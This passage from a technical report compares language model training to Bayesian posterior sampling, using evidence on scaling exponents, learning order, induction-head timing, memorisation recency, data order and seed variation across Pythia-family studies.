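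With a fixed amount of data, a single pass can miss information that repeated passes would recover. This agrees with Chai and Xiong's finding that a second epoch on text helps nearly as much as fresh data. It also limits Aitchison's argument, because an unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee that one pass makes the best use of the examples. A single pass can still beat ridge regression. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) describes a "one-sided near-domination" of ridge regression by SGD on some natural overparameterised problems.

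The SGD bounds also produce a scaling law. Apart from logarithmic factors, a single pass over n examples learns the directions with curvature above a constant divided by n, as long as the learning rate stays close to the largest stable value. If the curvatures follow i^(−a), that is about n^(1/a) directions. Each one adds an error of about 1/n from noise, so noise costs n^(1/a) / n in total. If the true weights are all about the same size, the directions that haven't been learned add an error that shrinks at the same rate. The excess loss then falls as

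n^(−(a − 1)/a)

This has the same form as the data term in the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models. The two versions of that fit have exponents of 0.285 and 0.366, which would require *a* to be about 1.4 and 1.6 respectively. The match is only suggestive, since language models aren't linear and aren't trained with squared error.

The exponent also can't show whether training resembles Bayesian inference. When the true weights are all about the same size, ridge regression with the Bayesian penalty improves at the same rate as SGD. Two methods can have the same exponent while one leaves far more variance in the low-curvature directions than the other.

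Large batches may widen that difference. The learning rate can't keep growing with the batch size, because steps that are too large increase the loss in the steepest direction. A run with very large batches therefore takes fewer steps without a matching increase in step size, and its training time t falls behind the number of examples. For example, if a is 1.4, a posterior given 1,000 examples would have learned roughly the 139 steepest directions, while a run with a training time of 10 would have learned only about five. By this measure, an unfinished run resembles a posterior based on less data.

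Failing to learn low-curvature directions may not matter for some predictions. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors Using Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses SGD to draw posterior samples and reports that SGD often predicts accurately even when it converges slowly.

### What language models learn first

On a quadratic loss, training learns the steepest directions first, so a run that stops early has learned the flattest directions least. Language models also learn some things much earlier than others.

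In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested the Pythia models on artificial text that reproduces only some statistics of the Pile, Pythia's training collection. In one version, each token is drawn at random according to its frequency in the Pile. In another, each token depends only on the one before it, with the same pair frequencies as the Pile. A model that uses only token frequencies should do well on the first version, and one that also uses pair frequencies should do well on the second.

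The models did best on the frequency-only text first and on the text with pair statistics slightly later, both between about 64 and 256 steps. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to use longer contexts that this text didn't have. In the larger models it fell again, as they learned to pick up the statistics of a sequence while reading it. Pythia-12B clearly showed this ability on the pair text only after step 8,000. Smaller models tended to get worse on the artificial text again late in training.

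Image classifiers learned in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues shifted the average colours and correlations between pixels in each image to match those of a different class. Early in training, networks often assigned the altered images to the new class. One network reached over 40% accuracy on the new labels after about 1,000 steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later in training, the networks largely ignored these changes.

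Belrose and colleagues explain why networks learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones by expanding a network's loss as a series. Simple statistics appear in the early terms and complicated ones in later terms. In a newly initialised network, the early terms account for much more of the loss, so gradient descent reduces them first. Belrose and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not prove that the terms must become important in order.

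All of this happens at the start of a run, since step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through Pythia's 143,000 steps. A language model therefore still learns common words and phrases if training stops before convergence. It is more likely to miss rare facts, because the frequency effect that Biderman and colleagues found in the larger models emerged only about 45% of the way through training.

### Steps, tokens and model size

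The posterior picture and gradient flow lead to different predictions about when a model acquires a skill. If training followed a posterior, the skill should appear after the same number of tokens regardless of batch size. Under gradient flow, the timing depends on the number of updates times the learning rate, so changing only the batch size should not change how many updates the skill takes to appear.

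Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured this for one well-studied mechanism. An induction head is a component of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters for one epoch on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (in sequences) and the context size C (in tokens per sequence). They also used published checkpoints of larger Pythia models. The number of updates before induction heads appeared was close to

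U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with up to 7 billion parameters. For a batch of about 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, roughly the batch size used to train the Pythia models, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 800 million tokens.

The exponent on batch size would be 1 if only tokens mattered and 0 if only updates mattered, as in gradient flow. The measured value is 0.37, somewhat closer to gradient flow. For example, raising the batch from 16 to 512 sequences cuts updates by a factor of 3.6 but increases tokens by a factor of 8.9. A posterior can't account for that increase, because it doesn't depend on how the tokens are divided into batches. The comparison with gradient flow assumes the same learning rate across batch sizes. Less gradient noise may also explain some of the reduction in updates.

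Model size had no significant effect on the timing of the change. In a free-energy crossover, the timing would depend on how much more complex the new solution was than the old one, so the result fits a crossover only if that difference stays about the same as the model grows. This is possible, since an induction head is a small mechanism and most of a larger model's extra weights have nothing to do with it.

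A skill's timing also depends on the data. Models formed no induction heads when the context had 16 tokens or fewer, and weaker ones when the training text contained fewer repeated pairs of tokens. Both a Bayesian learner and gradient descent would need such repetitions to learn that copying improves prediction, so this part of the result doesn't favour either account.

### Generalising before memorising

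With repeated data, stopping early can also preserve a general rule that longer training destroys. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained tiny transformers on an artificial language with 60 tokens in six categories and a grammar that specified only the order of the categories. Some combinations of tokens never appeared in training, so the researchers could test whether the models had learned the rule or only the examples.

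A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a six-token sentence, and one that has learned only the grammar needs 20.9. Getting below 20.9 requires information about which sentences were in the training set. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.9 for both training sentences and new ones in all three models. After that, the smallest model stayed there. In the largest, the number kept falling for training sentences and rose sharply for new ones.

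These runs lasted up to a million steps on a small dataset, so they are closer to the repeated training of Mingard and colleagues than to pretraining. They also show that convergence isn't always desirable, since the largest model was worse when fully trained. The extra training had replaced a simple rule with a list of examples, which is what a strong likelihood favors when every repetition counts as new evidence.

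### Whether "learned early" and "large volume" mean the same thing

If simple functions were always the quickest to learn and the largest in volume, the posterior picture would still roughly hold when training stops early. There is some reason to expect simple functions to have both properties. In the quadratic example, gradient flow and the posterior both fit steep directions before gentle ones, and differ only in how far they have got. The free-energy formula also predicts that simple solutions come first, and the volume around the Pythia checkpoints did shrink during training.

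But nearly any account of learning predicts that shrinkage, so observing it doesn't show that volume determined the order. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the poisoned image classifier's larger volume early in training to slower learning. The fair comparison is between functions that fit the data equally well, and learning speed and volume can rank those functions differently.

Volume and learning speed can be compared exactly in infinitely wide networks. One kernel determines the starting distribution, and therefore volume, while the neural tangent kernel determines the speed of learning. Because the neural tangent kernel contains the first kernel, functions favoured by one will often be favoured by the other. The overlap isn't complete, because if it were, ordinary training would produce posterior samples, and He and colleagues showed that it doesn't. In the example with two weights, volume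 favoured the weight with the larger starting variance, but learning speed was the same for both.

Gradient descent and a posterior also treat rare behaviours differently. A simple rule that applies to one token in a billion gains 15,000 nats of evidence in the earlier table of rare behaviours. If it needs only a few weights, a posterior would almost certainly include it. But the rule contributes only a billionth of the average loss, so the curvature in its direction is tiny, and gradient descent could take far longer than the run lasts to learn it, despite its large volume.

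The optimiser also affects the comparison, because Adam takes larger steps for weights with small gradients, which should speed up the learning of rare rules. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such optimisers also partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from their volume. They compare these optimisers to natural gradient descent, an idealised method that measures its steps by how much the function changes, not how much the weights change. They think that method would reduce the loss very efficiently but generalise badly. If they are right, speeding up training in directions with small gradients would bring it closer to what a posterior learns from rare data but further from the posterior's preference for simple functions.

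There is no direct evidence from language models yet. Belrose and colleagues recorded which statistics the Pythia models had learned at each checkpoint but didn't estimate volumes, while Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes for one small Pythia model without testing for particular statistics. Combining the two measurements would show whether volume drops when a model learns a new statistic. To find out whether an unfinished run is more likely to reach a solution that is quick to learn or one that is large in volume, researchers would still need to compare two such solutions with equal loss.

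## Whether the order of the data and the random seed matter

Two training runs on the same text give different networks if the random seed or document order differs. If pretraining samples from a posterior, a new seed gives another draw from the same distribution, and a new order leaves that distribution unchanged. Researchers can test both predictions without computing a language model's posterior.

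### Why a posterior ignores order

Suppose the training examples are independent of one another given the function that produced them. The likelihood is then a product with one factor for each example:

P(S | f) = P(x_1 | f) × P(x_2 | f) × … × P(x_n | f)

The order of the data doesn't affect the posterior, because the likelihood is a product and its factors can be multiplied in any order. With the four functions from the start of the report, the Bayesian average gave the observations A → 1, B → 1 and A → 0 probabilities of 0.42, 0.70 and 0.116. In the order A → 0, A → 1, B → 1, the probabilities would have been 0.58, 0.155 and 0.38. Both sets multiply to 0.034, so the prequential code length is the same.

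For text, the independent unit is roughly the document. A posterior over language models depends heavily on the order of words within a document, but not on the order in which documents arrive.

Two training runs with different data orders will nearly always end with different weights. That alone doesn't count against the posterior picture, because two draws from the same distribution also differ. The picture fails if, over many seeds, one order leads to some kinds of network more often than another order does.

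### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Statisticians call a sequence of observations exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence can be modeled as drawing one source at random from a fixed distribution, then drawing every observation independently from that source. The distribution over sources is a prior, and the probability of the data under each source is the likelihood.

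By de Finetti's theorem, a sequential predictor is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over independent sources only if the total probability it gives the data does not depend on their order. The prediction rule of such a predictor implies a prior, so nobody has to write one down.

The theorem applies only to sequences that can continue forever and stay exchangeable. Suppose two coin tosses always differ, with heads-tails and tails-heads equally likely. The pair is exchangeable, but no mixture of independent tosses could produce it, since any coin tossed twice independently can land the same way both times.

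*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives a simple necessary condition, which is that the next prediction may depend on past observations only through how often each value has occurred. A learner that gives more weight to recent observations violates this condition.

The learners in the discussion of Aitchison's argument stored only a probability for "yes" and moved it part of the way towards each new answer. The table gives the total probability that two such learners, both starting at 0.5, assign to three answers in different orders.

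| Order of the answers | Steps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | Steps of 1/3 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| yes, no, yes | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| no, yes, yes | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The learner with shrinking steps, which matches a Bayesian with a uniform prior, gives every order the same probability. The learner with constant steps gives a higher probability to the order that ends in two "yes" answers, so no prior over independent sources can reproduce its probabilities.

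The constant-step rule is a form of exponential smoothing. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) describes a property of this rule that is weaker than exchangeability. Given the past, the rule makes the same prediction for every future observation. Sequences with this property become approximately exchangeable in the long run, but that result applies to data that follow the learner's own predictions. If data did follow the constant-step learner's predictions, its probability for "yes" would eventually settle at 0 or 1, which is a strange assumption about most sources, including text.

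### One pass over 100 numbers

Estimating a mean shows how the step size determines the influence of each example. The learner sees 100 numbers once each and updates its estimate m after each one:

m_t = m_(t−1) + s_t × (x_t − m_(t−1))

This is the rule that the yes-or-no learners used, with step size s_t. If s_t is 1/t, the final estimate is the plain average, so the order of the numbers doesn't matter. If s_t is always 0.1, the newest number has a weight of 0.1, and each earlier number has 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. The third row uses a step size that falls from 0.1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve, the same shape as the learning rate schedules of Pythia and Olmo 3.

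| Step size | Weight of the newest number | Weight of the number 50 steps earlier | Weight of the first number | Size of a plain average with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 | 19 |
| Cosine, 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | about 75 |

Suppose the first 50 numbers are 0 and the last 50 are 1. The 1/t schedule gives 0.5, the constant step gives 0.995 and the cosine schedule gives 0.74. If the ones come first, the 1/t schedule still gives 0.5, but the constant step gives about 0.005 and the cosine schedule gives 0.26.

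The learning rate schedule therefore partly determines how closely a single pass matches Bayesian updating. For a fixed mean and a flat prior, the Bayesian estimate is the plain average, and lowering the step size late in the run brings the result closer to it. A constant step can still be reasonable if the mean drifts over time, because older numbers are then less relevant.

### Why this does not carry over directly to networks

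On a bowl-shaped loss, each direction in weight space effectively has its own step size, the learning rate times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 1 matches the constant-step row. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, each of the 100 examples has a weight of about 0.0001, so their order hardly matters, but the starting value keeps 99% of its influence. No single learning rate schedule can produce a 1/t step in both directions.

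Networks also differ from the running mean because they aren't linear. The running mean's final estimate is a weighted sum of the numbers, but the gradient from a document depends on the network's weights when the document arrives, so the document's effect depends on the documents before it. Early text can shape the internal features that the network uses to process later text, and its influence could last far longer than the running mean suggests.

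### Ten seeds at five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of random seeds. It compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same training settings and text collection. The seed determined both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. Documents were shuffled before being cut into sequences, so both the sequences and their order differed between runs. Because the seed changed the starting weights and the data order together, the design can't separate their effects.

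Final accuracy was usually similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for seeds more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size, using four question sets on which every model did better than random guessing. They found only two, both among the 410-million-parameter models. Those two runs also had spikes in their loss and sudden drops in accuracy, which looks more like unstable training than an unusual draw from a posterior.

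Van der Wal and colleagues also grouped checkpoints into five phases using statistics of the weights, such as their size and variance. Apart from the two outliers, runs with the same model size went through the phases in the same order and at similar times. All the runs had the same learning rate schedule, which may partly explain the similar timing.

Individual answers varied much more than average scores. The researchers measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when they think the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers, then settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. If models choose equally often among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two of them give different answers to 37.5% of the questions, even when their accuracy is nearly the same. But small models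 often have to guess, so the disagreements may be mostly about questions they can't answer.

### Whether recent text leaves a stronger trace

Biderman and colleagues tested whether a text's position in training affects how well a model memorises it, expecting later text to be memorised more often. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If position doesn't matter, the number of memorised sequences in each block of 512 should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant rate. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this distribution very well, and the researchers concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation.

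In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) studied the same family of models and reached a different conclusion. They measured how much the probability of a training sequence rose after the model trained on it. To remove the general improvement from learning more English, they subtracted the rise over the same period for sequences the model never trained on. They applied this method to about 14,000 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones during the models' first epoch.

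The immediate effect of training on a sequence was larger early in the run, when the learning rate was higher. At the end of the epoch, memorization was strongest for the most recent sequences, and many earlier ones no longer had a statistically significant effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early updates overwrite older information, while smaller later updates preserve it. This resembles the running mean with a falling step. Pythia's learning rate was still about a third of its peak at the end of this epoch, so the recency effect might be weaker at the end of a full run.

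The running mean doesn't match all the results. In larger models, the average effect of a sequence levelled off after about 25,000 further steps, whereas under a constant-step mean it would keep shrinking. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, no lasting effect was detectable.

Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Biderman's team to the different measures and statistical methods. The exact-match test is much less sensitive, because a sequence can become far more probable and still fail on one wrong token. It can also count text as memorized when the model would have predicted it without training on it. The evidence for a recency effect is therefore stronger than the evidence against it, at least for individual passages, and an exact posterior wouldn't show such an effect.

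Biderman and colleagues also reran the last 21 billion tokens of training, about 7% of the run, from a checkpoint, with most masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This reduced stereotypical answers on a test about occupations at all four model sizes they tried. The 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. In a Bayesian posterior, the altered text would be 7% of the evidence, so such a large change suggests that late text has extra weight. But the researchers didn't make the same replacement early in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from timing.

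Fine-tuning, or further training of a pretrained model, can leave a record of the order in which the model saw the data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in six stages, each about a different group of famous people under invented names. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to tell which stage a name came from. For names the probe hadn't seen, it distinguished the first stage from the last with about 90% accuracy.

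After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A posterior given all the data doesn't depend on the order of the stages, so a probe on a posterior sample could do no better than guessing. The effect also appeared when each stage lasted only one epoch and contained more varied examples, so it doesn't depend on repetition. When the model was fine-tuned on mixed data from the start, the probe did no better than guessing.

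The fine-tuning data were narrow and strictly divided into stages, unlike shuffled pretraining text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same kind of record would appear in a model trained from scratch.

### Pretraining on reordered text

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) has the closest test of data order in pretraining. Elgaar and Amiri changed only the order of the training sequences. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three measures of vocabulary: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters in all four orders, but models with a billion parameters only in random order and sorted by verb variety.

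The models went through the same broad phases of learning in every order, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. Sorting affected particular grammatical skills. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average across sizes up to 410 million parameters, though the largest of those models didn't benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. The order changed measures of training stability most in the smallest models and very little at 410 million parameters.

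Since every order contained the same sequences, a posterior that treats sequences as independent would predict no systematic difference between them. But Elgaar and Amiri trained three seeds per order only for the two smallest models, so some differences at other sizes may be due to the seed. Sorting also changed when different kinds of text appeared. Sorting by frequency, for example, put more code early in training and more web text late. The experiment can still show that order matters, but not which feature of the order is responsible.

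Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied whether early data make later data harder to learn. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and split the training into two halves. The first half was English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second was mostly English. At all three sizes, models that began with something other than English ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English.

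This looks like an effect of early data that would have faded from a running mean. However, the models that began with English trained on it in both halves, so they saw far more English, and a posterior given more English text would also predict English better. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for training to largely converge, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

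Their experiments on small image classifiers are harder to explain this way. Some networks trained first on images with random labels, then for much longer on mostly correct ones. Narrow networks that started with random labels still did worse on the correct task after their performance levelled off, although they had largely forgotten the random labels. The gap nearly disappeared in wide networks. Early training can therefore have a lasting effect that depends on a network's spare capacity, and language models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter may have little of it.

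### What agreement between seeds can show

If training samples from a posterior concentrated on similar functions, different seeds should give similar results. But any optimiser would also give similar results with enough data, because the loss rules out most other functions. Close agreement can even be a sign that the runs are not posterior samples, since runs of noiseless gradient flow differ far less along steep directions than posterior samples do.

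It is more useful to compare how much the runs differ. In a regular model with 410 million parameters, draws from one region of the posterior would vary in total training loss by about 14,000 nats, the square root of half the number of parameters. Over 300 billion tokens, that is about 0.00000005 nats per token. Two runs whose losses differed by 0.001 nats per token would look identical on most plots, but that difference is about 20,000 times as large. Real networks aren't regular, and different regions can have different losses, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why similar loss curves are weak evidence for posterior sampling.

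Ten seeds also can't rule out uncommon outcomes. If one run in twenty ended in a different kind of solution, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten seeds showed it.

Benchmarks can also miss differences between models, because they mostly test inputs similar to the training text. In the small example with inputs A, B and C, two draws from the 0-1 posterior would always agree on a benchmark made up of A and B, but disagree about C 41% of the time. Language models trained with different seeds could likewise agree closely on standard tests and still behave differently on rare combinations of topics or long passages of their own writing.
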